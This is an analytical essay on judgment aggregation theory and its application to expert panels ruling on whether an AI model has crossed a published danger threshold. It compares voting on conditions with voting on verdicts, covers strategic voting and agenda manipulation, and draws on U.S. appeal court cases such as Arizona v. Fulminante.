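Slavkovik (2016) points out in *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* that groups can still reach decisions despite the impossibility results. There are many ways to do so, but none has every desirable property. List and Pettit consider what a group would gain by dropping each requirement.

Dropping anonymity means giving someone special authority. In the extreme case, that person's answers become the panel's. A milder version lets a chair decide only when the votes conflict, perhaps with a right of appeal if enough members object. List and Pettit see something like this in companies, where directors keep the company's positions coherent but shareholders can revolt.

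A panel could also give up completeness by leaving some questions open. If it accepts only what its members accept unanimously, it will never contradict itself, but List and Pettit warn that such a group may end up in "suspended animation". A large enough supermajority short of unanimity can also guarantee consistency. For a danger threshold, an open verdict doesn't settle whether the safeguards apply, so the framework would need to say what happens by default. OpenAI in effect set such a default when it acted because it could not rule out Critical capability. If the panel may leave questions open but must still accept whatever follows from its answers, the agendas that forced a dictatorship now force an oligarchy. An oligarchy is better than a dictatorship, but any of its members can still block an answer.

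List and Pettit reject tolerating contradictions. A panel that accepts both conditions but denies the verdict they imply gives the developer no usable instruction. If the panel declines to draw that verdict, it hides the conflict without resolving it.

A panel that gives up independence has far more options. It can vote on the conditions and derive the verdict, settle the questions in a fixed order, or choose the consistent set of answers closest to the members' votes. In each case, votes on one question affect the answer to another.

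The remaining option is to drop universal domain and require the rule to handle only the profiles that are likely to arise, rather than every possible one. A panel could then keep majority voting on every question, provided that its members disagree in an orderly way.

### Panelists on a single scale

List (2002), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, identifies a kind of orderly disagreement called unidimensional alignment. A panel's answers are aligned if the panelists can stand in a line so that, for every question, everyone who answers "yes" is on one side of everyone who answers "no". The order must be the same for every question, including the verdict, but the dividing point may differ.

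In this invented example for the cybersecurity threshold, V holds if and only if (A and B and C) or (D and E). The five panelists are ordered from least to most alarmed.

| | Panelist 4 | Panelist 2 | Panelist 5 | Panelist 1 | Panelist 3 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: unknown flaws | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | **yes, 4–1** |
| B: many hardened systems | no | no | no | yes | yes | **no, 2–3** |
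| C: no human help | no | no | yes | yes | yes | **yes, 3–2** |
| D: novel attacks, start to finish | no | no | no | no | yes | **no, 1–4** |
| E: only a goal needed | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | **yes, 5–0** |
| V: crossed? | no | no | no | yes | yes | **no, 2–3** |

The majority's answers match those of Panelist 5, who stands in the middle, because any majority that starts from one end of the line has to include the middle person. That person is therefore on the winning side of every question. Their answers are consistent, so the panel's are too. With an even number of panelists, the panel accepts whatever the two middle members agree on, and any question that divides them is tied. List also proves that, apart from such ties, majority voting is the only rule that meets the other requirements on all aligned profiles.

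The three panelists in the case that first produced the conflict can't be put in such an order. If the panelist who accepts both conditions is in the middle, the votes on whether the threshold has been crossed run no, yes, no. If either of the others is in the middle, the votes on the condition that this panelist rejects run yes, no, yes.

Alignment is plausible when a single attitude explains most of the disagreement. On a danger panel, that attitude could be how much evidence each member wants before saying yes, with some conditions easier to accept than others. If the "yes" votes on every condition come from the more alarmed end of the panel, so do the "yes" votes on the verdict, as long as the threshold combines the conditions using only "and" and "or". Alignment is less likely if the panelists are specialists who are each skeptical about a different part of the case.

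Majority voting can be consistent without alignment. List's introduction describes a weaker condition, value restriction, which requires every minimal contradiction to contain two answers that no panelist accepts together. For a "p and q" threshold, the majority verdicts can conflict only if at least one panelist accepts both p and q, another accepts only p, and another accepts only q. A panel can check whether value restriction holds after a vote, but it still needs a backup rule in case it doesn't.

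### Whether discussion helps

If panelists talk before they vote, their answers may fall into a suitable order even if they still disagree. It may be enough for them to agree on what they are disagreeing about, which theorists call meta-agreement. Ottonelli and Porello (2012) write in *On the elusive notion of meta-agreement* that this idea is attractive because critics think full consensus is too demanding and leaves too little room for pluralism.

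The evidence comes mainly from preferences, where the analogous condition is single-peakedness. Preferences are single-peaked if the options can be arranged in a line so that each person likes options less the farther they are from their favorite. *Deliberation, single-peakedness, and the possibility of meaningful democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) compared participants' preferences before and after discussion in Deliberative Polls and found that the preferences moved closer to single-peakedness. An earlier version of the study reported that the change was larger on less salient issues and among people who seemed to have deliberated more effectively, and that it was not merely a by-product of greater agreement on the substance.

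This is encouraging, but the study's task was quite different from a danger determination. Participants ranked options rather than answering logically linked questions about facts. The study also found smaller gains on highly salient issues, and whether a model has dangerous abilities is likely to be highly salient to the people who rule on it.

Simulation results are more mixed. *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation* (Rafiee Rad and Roy, 2021) found that discussion tended to bring preferences closer to a related pattern that lets people be indifferent between several top options. But when the simulated participants were strongly biased toward their own opinions, discussion tended to make the group's preferences less coherent. Both results held whether or not the participants reached meta-agreement. So discussion might reduce coherence on a panel of confident specialists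 who give little weight to one another's views.

How the panel organizes the discussion may matter too. *Group communication and the transformation of judgments* (List, 2011) proves that, under some initially plausible conditions on group discussion, nobody can change their mind. List concludes that useful discussion has to consider connected statements together rather than one at a time. A panel that took this advice would discuss a threshold's conditions alongside the verdict, instead of settling each item before moving to the next.

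### Whether conditions and verdict deserve the same treatment

List and Pettit admit that systematicity is "undeniably a demanding condition", but defend it as a way to treat all statements even-handedly. Mongin thinks it has no normative standing and can be defended only on technical grounds, because it ignores what the statements mean. It also makes the conditions and the verdict interchangeable, although the conditions are reasons for the verdict and not the reverse. Mongin attributes this last point to Chapman's *Rational Aggregation* (2002).

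The objection seems right for a written danger threshold. The text defines the verdict in terms of the conditions, so a vote on the verdict has a different role from a vote on a condition, and a panel need not count them the same way.

Dropping systematicity is not enough to remove the problem, because the theorem about dictators assumes only independence, which lets a panel use a different rule for each question. Thresholds as ordinary as "F or (G and H)" still force a dictatorship. To avoid this, the panel has to let the votes on some questions affect the answers to others.

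There is a better case for keeping independence. If each answer depends only on the votes on that question, whoever draws up the agenda can't change an answer by adding or removing other questions. This matters for danger thresholds because the way someone splits the text into conditions can decide the outcome. But Mongin argues that such a rule takes no account of people's reasons for accepting or rejecting a statement. That is a serious defect when a panel's job is to apply a list of reasons.

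Requiring independence only for the conditions, and only respect for a unanimous vote on the verdict, can still force a dictatorship. Dietrich and Mongin proved this, and the cybersecurity threshold has the properties that their theorem requires. The problem arises under majority voting, where every condition can pass even when all the panelists reject the verdict, as in the earlier case where each rejected a different condition.

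Whether this is a reason to abandon separate votes on the conditions depends on how much a unanimous verdict is worth. Mongin doubts that it always deserves respect, because people can agree on a verdict for incompatible reasons. Suppose a model can cross a threshold by any of three routes, and each of three panelists thinks only one route is open, but each picks a different one. They all say "crossed", but each thinks the others are wrong about why. Mongin calls this spurious unanimity. A panel that shares Mongin's doubt can keep voting on the conditions separately and accept that the votes will sometimes imply a verdict that none of its members holds.

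## Voting on the conditions and deriving the verdict

The premise-based procedure derives the verdict from the panel's votes on the conditions. It never gives contradictory answers if the list of conditions is well chosen. However, most panelists, or even all of them, may reject the verdict.

### How the procedure works

Pettit pictures a chair who calls for a show of hands on each condition and then lets logic decide the outcome. For OpenAI's Critical cybersecurity threshold, this would take four steps:

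1. Before anyone votes, the panel fixes the conditions, A to E, and the formula, "(A and B and C) or (D and E)".
2. Each panelist answers yes or no on every condition, and the majority's answer becomes the panel's.
3. The chair applies the formula. If A, B and C pass, the model has crossed the threshold, whatever happened to D and E.
4. The panel publishes the verdict and its answer on each condition, ideally with the vote counts.

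A panel with an even number of members also needs a rule for ties. Dietrich (2006), in *Judgment aggregation: (im)possibility theorems*, resolves every tie in favor of the negative statement, so the result of a tie depends on how the question is worded. If C says that the model works alone and the panel ties on C, it rejects C. If the panel instead ties on whether the model needs human help, the answer is no, and the panel accepts C.

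The procedure can still fail if the conditions are badly chosen, because the panel's majority answers on them may contradict each other. Endriss, Grandi and Porello (2012), in *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation*, point out that the conditions must therefore pass the usual test for majority voting, which is that no minimal contradiction among the possible answers involves more than two of them. Conditions A to E pass because they can be true or false in any combination. The list can't include both a route and its parts, however. If the chair added "Is the exploit route open?" as a sixth condition, A, B and C could each get a majority while the sixth failed, which is the same contradiction as before.

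The conditions must also determine the verdict for every possible combination of votes, as A to E do. The two means listed in OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity do not always determine it, because a model could cross the threshold by some other means. A panel that voted no on both would have no verdict.

When the conditions are independent and together settle every other question, and the panel has an odd number of members, Dietrich proves that simple majority voting on the conditions is the only rule that counts panelists equally, treats all conditions and their negations alike, never lets extra support defeat an answer, and always gives a complete and consistent result. On a panel of five, for example, the rule must pick a side in a 3–2 vote. If it sided with the two, it would have to reject their answer once a third panelist joined them. This is a good argument for simple majorities,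 but a developer may not want to treat yes and no alike, since a missed danger and a false alarm can differ greatly in the harm they do.

### Reasons the panel must answer for

Pettit's case for the procedure starts from deliberative democracy, the ideal that members with equal votes should discuss an issue openly and then vote on what they think best for everyone. Pettit finds this ideal ambiguous because it requires people to be guided by reasons without specifying whether each member's answers must be coherent or the group's must. Voting on the verdict requires coherence only from the members, while voting on the conditions requires it from the group. Pettit calls the second approach collectivizing reason and prefers it wherever it is feasible. According to List, the central argument is that people can contest a group's decisions, and the group can justify them, only if its judgments are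 consistent.

This seems persuasive for danger determinations. Suppose a panel finds that a model has crossed by the exploit route, with votes of 5–0 on A, 3–2 on B and 4–1 on C. The developer can see that B is the weak point and pay for tests on more hardened systems. And if the panel counted six systems as "many" in the spring but seven as too few in the fall, an outsider can ask why. Both would learn much less from a verdict alone. Accuracy is another argument for voting on the conditions. De Clippel and Eliaz, in *Premise-Based versus Outcome-Based Information Aggregation*, find that a group with a common interest pools its information better that way.

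However, the panel's published reasons may not be those of any panelist. Different majorities can pass A, B and C even if nobody accepts all three. An outsider who asks a panelist to defend the verdict could then find that the panelist doesn't believe it. Pettit acknowledges this drawback, and does not think a group has to use the premise-based procedure to be consistent. It could instead vote on both the conditions and the verdict and, if the answers clash, revise either the verdict or its answer on a condition. A danger panel could, for instance, reopen the condition with the closest vote. That would make its reasons consistent with its verdict, but it would also let the panel pick a verdict and then find reasons to fit.

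### When the panel overrules all its members

The procedure works worst when the panelists agree on the verdict for different reasons. In the table below, all three panelists reject D, so only the exploit route matters, which requires A, B and C. Each panelist rejects a different one of these three conditions.

| | A: unknown flaws | B: many hardened systems | C: no human help | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
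| Panelist 1 | no | yes | yes | **not crossed** |
| Panelist 2 | yes | no | yes | **not crossed** |
| Panelist 3 | yes | yes | no | **not crossed** |
| Panel | yes, 2–1 | yes, 2–1 | yes, 2–1 | **crossed** |

OpenAI would have to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards, on the strength of a finding that no panelist believes.

The opposite failure requires conditions that are each enough on their own. For example, a model might cross a threshold if it can disable power grids, banks or hospitals. If each panelist is convinced about only one target, and a different one, they all believe the model has crossed the threshold. But a majority votes no on every target, so the derived verdict is no. Endriss and colleagues use the same pattern of votes to show that the procedure can violate unanimity.

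| | Power grids | Banks | Hospitals | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panelist 1 | yes | no | no | **crossed** |
| Panelist 2 | no | yes | no | **crossed** |
| Panelist 3 | no | no | yes | **crossed** |
| Panel | no, 1–2 | no, 1–2 | no, 1–2 | **not crossed** |

This looks like the worse mistake for a safety rule, because no safeguards follow even though everyone on the panel thinks the model is dangerous. A defender of the procedure can answer that the panel's agreement is what Mongin calls spurious unanimity, and that if the majority is right about every target, all three panelists are wrong about the verdict. That is a fair reply, but accepting it requires a lot of trust in three 2–1 votes.

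With majority voting and an odd panel, a plain "and" threshold needs at least three conditions before the panel can pass every condition even though every panelist rejects the verdict. Suppose there are only two conditions and everyone rejects the verdict. Each panelist must reject at least one condition, so more than half the panel votes "no" on at least one of the two, and that condition fails. OpenAI's exploit route has three conditions, the minimum for this to happen.

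Dietrich and Mongin (2010), in *The Premiss-Based Approach to Judgment Aggregation*, worked out exactly when a panel that decides each condition separately, by majority or otherwise, can respect every unanimous answer, including one on the verdict. For a panel of at least three that must give complete and consistent answers, only a dictatorship does so if the threshold has all of the following properties:

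- Some minimal contradiction contains answers to at least three conditions.
- Some minimal contradiction becomes consistent if the answers to two of its conditions are reversed.
- Chains of forced answers lead from every answer on a condition to every other.
- The conditions always settle the verdict.

If any of these is missing, some other rule will work.

The cybersecurity threshold has all four. "A, B, C, not crossed" is a minimal contradiction with three conditions, and changing the answers on A and B to no makes it consistent. One chain runs from A to "not B" (given C and "not crossed"), then to D (given "crossed"), to "not E" (given "not crossed"), and back to A (given "crossed"). Similar chains reach the remaining answers.

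If only the exploit route existed, the panel could avoid overruling a unanimous "not crossed" by requiring more than two thirds of the votes for each of A, B and C. Fewer than a third of the panelists could then have rejected any condition that passed, so if all three passed, at least one panelist must have accepted them all. But the actual threshold has a second route, and with two routes the higher bar can make the panel overrule a unanimous "crossed". Suppose two of three panelists think that only the exploit route is open, and the third, who rejects B, thinks that only the strategy route is. All three say "crossed". With a bar above two thirds, B fails because one panelist rejects it and D fails because two do, so the panel says "not crossed". The theorem shows that no other choice of bars would protect both kinds of unanimous verdict.

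On an odd panel, majority voting on F, G and H never overrules a unanimous verdict on Anthropic's research threshold, "F or (G and H)", because none of the threshold's minimal contradictions contains answers to more than two conditions. If everyone says "crossed" but F fails, then most panelists reject F and must accept both G and H, which therefore pass. If everyone says "not crossed", nobody accepts F, and G and H cannot both pass, because their majorities would share a panelist who accepted both and so would have to say "crossed". The same is true of any threshold that can be met in two ways, each requiring at most two conditions. To get this guarantee, a drafter could merge two of OpenAI's exploit conditions into one.

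Dietrich and Mongin also consider panels that vote on the link between conditions and verdict. If the logic does not define "if" purely by a truth table, rejecting a link may leave the verdict open, and rules other than dictatorship become possible. But majority voting can still overrule a unanimous panel, and they conclude that the paradox is "tenacious".

### How the list of conditions can decide the verdict

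Merging conditions has a cost of its own, because it can change the outcome when nobody has changed their mind. Condition A covers both finding unknown flaws and turning them into working exploits. A panel could reasonably treat these as one question or two. Suppose everyone accepts B and C and rejects D:

| | Finds unknown flaws | Builds the exploits | A: does both | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
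| Panelist 1 | yes | yes | yes | **crossed** |
| Panelist 2 | yes | no | no | **not crossed** |
| Panelist 3 | no | yes | no | **not crossed** |
| Majority | yes, 2–1 | yes, 2–1 | no, 1–2 | |

If the panel votes on A as a whole, A fails and the verdict is "not crossed". If it votes on the two parts separately, both pass and the verdict is "crossed". Splitting an "and" condition can only push the panel toward "crossed", since any majority for the whole is also a majority for each part. Someone who wanted the safeguards to apply would therefore favor a longer list of conditions, and someone who wanted a release would favor a shorter one. Splitting an "or" condition can only push the panel toward "not crossed". Merging all the conditions into one question is the same as voting on the verdict directly.

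Rewording a condition can have the same effect as splitting it. Dietrich shows this with a cabinet that votes on whether it can afford a deficit and whether to spend more on education, and the same can happen with OpenAI's strategy route. Suppose one panelist accepts both D and E, another accepts only D, and the third accepts neither. A vote on D and E closes the route, because E fails 1–2. But the chair could replace E with a natural-sounding follow-up: "If the model can carry out novel attacks, does it need only a high-level goal?" The third panelist thinks the model can't carry out such attacks, and in classical logic an "if" statement with a false first half is true, so they vote yes. The follow-up and D then each pass 2–1, and together they open the route. A real panelist might well refuse to answer the follow-up, so the panel would need a rule for refusals.

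The chair could get the same result by asking whether D and E have the same answer. This version is harder to object to on logical grounds, because answers to D and the new question together settle exactly what answers to D and E would settle. Dietrich calls this kind of change logical agenda manipulation. A stronger form of independence would prevent it, but for any agenda with at least two genuinely different questions, the only complete and consistent rules that satisfy it are dictatorships and rules that ignore the votes.

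Cariani, Pauly and Snyder (2008), in *Decision framing in judgment aggregation*, argue that a group's judgments should not depend on which of several equivalent descriptions it uses. In a 2007 talk, Cariani and colleagues credited Bovens and Rabinowicz with observing that the premise-based procedure violates this requirement.

A written threshold provides some protection, because nobody can tailor the list of conditions to the votes if the developer publishes that list before testing a model. But OpenAI does not specify in its threshold whether finding flaws and exploiting them are separate conditions, so the list would have to be more explicit than the threshold. Developers also revise their thresholds, sometimes with a particular model in mind. Dietrich leaves open how a group should choose its conditions, and calls this a practically important question.

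### Voting against a condition to change the verdict

Panelists can also change the outcome by misreporting their own views. In the three-member case with the threshold "p and q", Panelist 1 accepts both conditions, Panelist 2 accepts only p, and Panelist 3 accepts only q, so Panelists 2 and 3 believe that the model has not crossed the threshold.

| | p | q | Derived verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| All vote honestly | yes, 2–1 | yes, 2–1 | **crossed** |
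| Panelist 2 votes no on p | no, 1–2 | yes, 2–1 | **not crossed** |
| Panelists 2 and 3 vote no on both | no, 1–2 | no, 1–2 | **not crossed** |

Panelist 2 accepts p but can get the verdict they think is right by voting against it. Panelist 3 could do the same by voting against q. Neither has to guess how the other will vote. Dietrich and List note in their work on strategic voting that a panelist who cares only about preventing "crossed" never does worse by voting no on both conditions than by voting honestly, and sometimes does better. With an "or" threshold, a panelist who wants "crossed" has the same reason to vote yes on every condition.

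The last row of the table should worry anyone who likes the procedure for Pettit's reasons. The verdict now matches what most panelists believe, but the record lists both conditions as unmet even though two of the three panelists accept each one. The developer would therefore plan its next tests around false findings.

Dietrich and List separate the opportunity to manipulate a vote from the incentive to do so. They prove that a rule offers no opportunity exactly when each answer depends only on the votes on that question and extra votes for an answer never count against it. The premise-based procedure meets this standard for the conditions but not for the verdict, which depends on the votes on the conditions. If chains of forced answers link the whole agenda, as they do for the cybersecurity threshold, only a dictatorship rules out manipulation while giving complete, consistent answers and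 leaving every answer possible. This parallels the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a 1970s result that in elections with three or more possible winners, every rule except dictatorship sometimes rewards insincere voting.

Whether panelists would misreport their views depends on what they care about. Dietrich and List call people outcome-oriented if they want the group to share their view of the verdict and don't mind what it concludes about the conditions. Reason-oriented people want the group to share their views on the conditions, whatever verdict follows. If all the panelists are reason-oriented, none can gain by misreporting, so the premise-based procedure is strategy-proof.

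If the panelists are all outcome-oriented, the procedure gives the same verdict as a vote on the verdict itself. Everyone who believes "crossed" can safely vote yes on every condition, and everyone who believes "not crossed" can safely vote no on every condition. Each condition then gets exactly as many yes votes as the verdict would. Dietrich and List prove this for plain "and" and "or" thresholds, but the argument also covers mixed ones, because another yes on a condition can never turn "crossed" into "not crossed". The unanimity failures therefore depend on panelists voting honestly. In either of the earlier tables, a single panelist who voted for their preferred verdict on every condition would have prevented the failure.

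Dietrich and List treat the question of which motive voters have as an empirical one. Deliberative democrats tend to expect reason-oriented voters, while economists tend to expect voters who care mainly about the verdict. On a danger panel, the duty to halt development or add safeguards follows from the verdict, so many panelists probably care most about the verdict. They would care more about the findings on the conditions if those findings set precedents for later models.

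Some panelists may have neither motive. Dietrich and List imagine the owner of an oil company who believes that carbon emissions cause global warming but does not want the group to say so, because the group would then raise taxes on emissions. A panelist whose employer would lose money from a "crossed" verdict could be in the same position. That person can vote no on the conditions or on the verdict, and the strategy-proofness results don't apply to them. For such panelists, rules about conflicts of interest are likely to matter more than the method of counting votes.

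Endriss and colleagues studied whether the difficulty of manipulation could protect the procedure. They considered a panelist who wants the panel to disagree with them on as few questions as possible, counting both conditions and conclusions. The result of the premise-based procedure is easy to compute, but working out whether such a panelist can gain by lying is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast on every large agenda. This gives a danger threshold little protection, because five conditions allow only 32 sets of answers, and a panelist who can predict the other votes could check them all with a spreadsheet.

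### Recorded reasons and specialist votes

A panel could require its members to give a written reason, based on the test report, for every vote. Panelist 2 would then have to defend a no on p to colleagues who had seen the same evidence. This should work fairly well for factual disputes, such as whether a flaw was already in the training data. It would work less well for a condition like B, because a panelist who wants "not crossed" can always say that six systems are not "many". It also wouldn't stop honest panelists from overruling themselves. But each of the three who rejected a different exploit condition would at least learn that two colleagues disagreed on the point that decided their verdict, and might then change their mind.

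Another option is to let specialists decide the conditions they know best. Experts in software flaws could rule on A, and people who run attack exercises could rule on D. Each group would decide only some of the conditions, so nobody could vote no on all of them. But when a threshold requires all its conditions, a group can block a "crossed" verdict by rejecting just one, and a single insincere vote counts for more in a small group than in the full panel.

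Specialist voting also makes it easier to overrule a unanimous panel. Suppose one specialist decides p and another decides q, and each accepts their own condition but doubts the other's. Both would say "not crossed", but the procedure returns "crossed", and this time two conditions are enough. The result is easier to defend than the earlier ones if the expertise is real, because each specialist doubts something the other knows better. If the conditions depend on what "many" or "human intervention" means, it is much less clear who the specialist would be.

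## Voting on the verdict alone

A panel that votes only on the verdict can never reach a finding that all its members reject. Under this conclusion-based procedure, panelists can assess the threshold however they like, because the chair counts only their answers to V. For OpenAI's Critical cybersecurity threshold, one panelist might check conditions A to E in order while another starts from the worst attack in the test report.

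Theorists have mostly neglected voting on the verdict alone. Endriss and colleagues leave it out of their analysis because it gives no group answers on the conditions. Slavkovik considers the lack of group answers unacceptable in general, though perhaps tolerable in law. Legal scholars take the procedure more seriously because American appeal judges have traditionally voted this way.

### Judging the question as a whole

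Verdict voting doesn't require the panel to agree on how the threshold divides into conditions, so a chair can't change the result by splitting condition A in two or rewording E. It also works when the listed conditions don't settle the verdict, as with OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity. A panelist who finds that the model crosses that threshold in an unlisted way can vote "crossed".

In *The Many as One*, Kornhauser and Sager argue that there is no general reason to prefer people's judgments about small facts to their judgments about large ones. Someone who has run attack exercises for years may be confident that a model could not break a hardened network but unable to say which condition it fails. A vote on the conditions would lose that knowledge.

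It would also lose information about confidence. Suppose a threshold requires both p and q, and the panelists treat the two as independent:

| | Chance of p | Chance of q | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panelist 1 | 60% | 60% | 36% |
| Panelist 2 | 60% | 5% | 3% |
| Panelist 3 | 5% | 60% | 3% |

If each panelist votes yes on whatever they think is more likely than not, both conditions pass 2–1 and the verdict derived from them is "crossed". But no panelist puts the chance that the model has crossed the threshold above 36 percent, so they would reject that verdict 3–0 in a direct vote.

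With other numbers, the verdict vote conflicts with the panelists' average estimate. If Panelist 1 is 95 percent sure that each condition is met, and the other two are each 95 percent sure of one and 45 percent sure of the other, the verdict vote is 2–1 for "not crossed". Yet the panelists' average estimate of the probability that the model has crossed is about 59 percent. Kornhauser and Sager use a similar pair of examples, about a climate policy, to argue against always favoring either procedure.

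Their argument for weighing the case as a whole is weaker when a text defines the verdict. They accept that legal doctrine fixes which reasons count in court, and a written threshold fixes them in much the same way. A panelist who thinks the model meets neither route to the Critical threshold but still votes "crossed" is applying a different threshold. Letting panelists weigh the case as a whole is more useful where the text is open-ended or vague.

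Voting on the verdict alone also removes panelists' incentive to vote against a condition they think is met. In a majority vote between two verdicts, a vote for one can never help the other. A panelist who cares only about the panel's verdict therefore gains nothing by misreporting their own, however the others vote.

That guarantee weakens if the panel also writes rules for later cases. In *Bargaining and Strategic Voting on Appellate Courts*, Parameswaran, Cameron and Kornhauser model courts that issue an outcome and a rule together. They find that judges may vote against their own view of the outcome, and that this is more likely when the case is extreme. If the majority on a danger panel drafted guidance for future panels, a member might similarly join a verdict they thought wrong to influence that guidance.

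### What a bare verdict leaves out

Suppose a panel votes 2–1 that a model has crossed the Critical threshold, with one member of the majority relying on the exploit route and the other on the strategy route, as in the first profile above. The developer now has to choose safeguards but can't tell from the vote which danger to plan for, and neither route has majority support. If the danger is that the model finds unknown flaws, the developer might give software makers early access so they can fix the flaws. If the danger is that it runs whole attacks from a single instruction, limits on long unsupervised sessions might matter more. A verdict of "not crossed" is no more informative, since it doesn't distinguish a model that narrowly failed one condition from one that failed them all.

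Voting on the verdict alone also leaves later panels without agreed reasons to guide them. *Collective Decision-Making without Paradoxes* compares a court's verdict with a decision by teachers about whether to buy an espresso machine. The teachers could perhaps manage without agreed reasons, but a defendant has a right to know the reasons for a conviction, and those reasons guide future verdicts. A danger determination seems closer to the court's verdict, since the developer will soon bring another model.

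### Conflicting verdicts on two models

Suppose a panel rules on one model in the spring and another in the fall. The spring model broke into six hardened systems, and an engineer restarted it twice after crashes. The fall model broke into seven and needed one restart. The panelists agree that both models meet condition A and that neither meets D. Each verdict therefore depends on whether six or seven systems are "many" (B) and whether a restart counts as human intervention (C). Between the two rulings, Panelist 4 replaces Panelist 2.

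| | Are six or seven systems "many"? | Does C allow restarts? | Spring model | Fall model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panelist 1 | yes | yes | **crossed** | **crossed** |
| Panelist 2 | yes | yes | **crossed** | – |
| Panelist 3 | yes | no | **not crossed** | **not crossed** |
| Panelist 4 | no | yes | – | **not crossed** |
| Panel | | | **crossed, 2–1** | **not crossed, 1–2** |

The spring verdict implies that six systems are "many" and that two restarts are acceptable. The fall verdict implies that seven systems are too few or that one restart is too many. No single reading of the threshold fits both verdicts, and the safeguards apply to the spring model but not to the fall model, which did better on both counts.

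A majority of each panel accepts the generous reading of both conditions, so a vote on the conditions would have given "crossed" both times. An outsider would probably guess, wrongly, that the new panel had adopted a stricter reading of one condition.

Two verdicts can't contradict each other in this way unless the panel's members or their readings change, because any two majorities of the same three people share at least one member, whose reading fits both verdicts. Three verdicts can, even if neither changes. The fall panel would say "crossed" for a model that broke into six systems without a restart, on the votes of Panelists 1 and 3. If Panelist 4 thinks that ten systems are "many", the panel would also say "crossed" for a model that broke into twelve with a restart, on the votes of Panelists 1 and 4. But it would say "not crossed" for a model that broke into six with a restart, although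 the first two verdicts together imply that it crossed.

Kornhauser and Sager describe the same difficulty in legislation. Suppose one law makes sense only if A is true and B is false, and another only if both are false. A legislature that passes both laws can't defend them with one set of reasons. They argue that anyone who wants each decision to be based on reasons must also want those reasons to be consistent across decisions, and they think this is too much to expect of legislatures. Consistency is easier for a danger panel, which applies one short text to a series of similar models.

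Voting on the conditions doesn't guarantee consistency over time either, since new members can change the majority view of what "many" means. But the record would show which interpretation had changed.

### How appeal courts count votes

Courts have long dealt with these problems. Levmore's *Ruling Majorities and Reasoning Pluralities* says that many appeal courts require a majority for the outcome of a case but not for the reasoning. American judges usually vote on the outcome, but Nash's *A context-sensitive voting protocol paradigm for multimember courts* found that they sometimes follow the votes on the issues instead. They have no apparent standard for when to do this, and judges in the same case may use different methods.

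One such case is *Arizona v. Fulminante*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1991. Oreste Fulminante was in federal prison when another prisoner, secretly a paid FBI informant, offered to protect him from other inmates if he told the truth about a rumor that he had killed a child. He confessed to killing his stepdaughter, and an Arizona court later convicted him of her murder and sentenced him to death. Arizona's Supreme Court ordered a new trial without that confession.

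The justices had to decide whether the informant had coerced the confession, whether courts may ever excuse the use of a coerced confession as a harmless error, and whether this error was harmless. Fulminante was entitled to a new trial if the confession was coerced and the error was not excusable.

| | Coerced? | Can such an error be harmless? | Harmless here? | New trial, on the justice's own analysis? |
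|---|---|---|---|---|
| White, Marshall, Blackmun, Stevens | yes | no | no | **yes** |
| Scalia | yes | yes | yes | **no** |
| Kennedy | no | yes | no | **no** |
| Rehnquist, O'Connor | no | yes | yes | **no** |
| Souter | no | yes | no stated view | **no** |
| Majority | yes, 5–4 | yes, 5–4 | no, 3–5 | **no, 4–5** |

If every justice had followed their own analysis, the conviction would have stood. But Kennedy set aside his own view and accepted the majority's finding of coercion, in the interests of "providing a clear mandate" to the Arizona court in a capital case. His was the deciding fifth vote for a new trial.

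Justice White had done something similar two years earlier in *Pennsylvania v. Union Gas*, which *I Vote This Way Because I'm Wrong* (Rogers, 1991) describes. Pennsylvania could be liable for cleanup costs only if a federal statute allowed the suit and the Constitution let Congress allow it. Each point had a 5–4 majority, but only four justices accepted both. White rejected the first point at length, then deferred to the majority on it and voted for liability. Scalia accepted the first point but rejected the second, and he did not defer to the majority on it. If White had also refused to defer, the state would have won.

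Such votes are very rare. Rogers (1996), in *"Issue Voting" by Multimember Appellate Courts*, examined more than 150 earlier Supreme Court cases in which a justice could have deferred like this. Only two justices had done so, both in the same 1971 case.

More often the Court lets the outcome conflict with the majorities on the issues. In *Hein v. Freedom from Religion Foundation*, the Court decided whether taxpayers could challenge certain government spending as unconstitutional support for religion. Friedman and Weymark (2021), in *Precedent-Based Judgment Aggregation in the U.S. Supreme Court*, count seven justices who treated an earlier ruling in favor of such challenges as still valid, and six who thought it applied. Only four thought both, so the taxpayers lost 5–4. The legal scholar David Cohen found eleven such conflicts over precedent in the Court's decisions before 2010.

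The true number of conflicts may be higher. Mongin (2018), in *The Present and Future of Judgement Aggregation Theory*, points out that conflicts are hard to recognize because judges don't always state their position on every issue. A judge who rejects one necessary condition doesn't need to discuss the others. Friedman and Weymark report that the legal scholars David Post and Steven Salop suggested a justice may also stay silent to hide such a conflict. If a danger panel published only its verdicts, nobody outside it could count its conflicts.

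Courts can limit the damage by publishing the judges' separate opinions. Rich and Knowlton (2025), in *Courts as Multivocal Group Agents*, argue that this lets a court use both procedures at once. The vote on the outcome settles the case for the parties, while majorities on individual issues can guide later cases. In Canada, even judges who dissent on the outcome can apparently contribute to a binding majority on an issue. Under the conventional American rule, courts count only the opinions that support the outcome and look for the narrowest ground they share. Friedman and Weymark note that this ground may be unclear when the votes conflict.

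This would suit a danger panel less well than a court. In a court case, the majorities on individual issues mostly affect other people later. A developer before the danger panel might learn that its model has not crossed the threshold, even though a majority reads each condition in a way that implies it has. The same developer could face this conflict again with its next model within months.

### Voting on how to vote

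In *The One and the Many*, Kornhauser and Sager (1993) propose that the judges choose between the two procedures by a preliminary vote, which they call a "metavote". Before voting, the judges would discuss whether the outcome or the reasons matter more, whether the issues are independent, and how serious the consequences are. They would also consider the court's internal management and its role in guiding lower courts.

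On a danger panel, these considerations could conflict. The need to guide later panels favors voting on the conditions, but a panel has reason to vote on the verdict if the conditions overlap so much that separate answers mean little. Serious consequences may not favor either procedure, because which one is more cautious depends on whether the threshold joins its conditions with "and" or "or".

Rogers argues that a judge who votes against the result of their own reasoning is acting arbitrarily, even if the court holds a preliminary vote first. Post and Salop argue the opposite, that judges should always defer to the majority on each issue. Under their rule, all nine justices in *Fulminante* would have voted for a new trial.

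Nash agrees with Kornhauser and Sager that the voting method should depend on the context, but thinks their proposal would cause too many disputes. Judges could disagree about the method as much as about the case, and the factors they are supposed to discuss make this more likely. Nash also objects that the proposal treats certain types of case differently. Nash would rely more on clear distinctions that apply to any subject.

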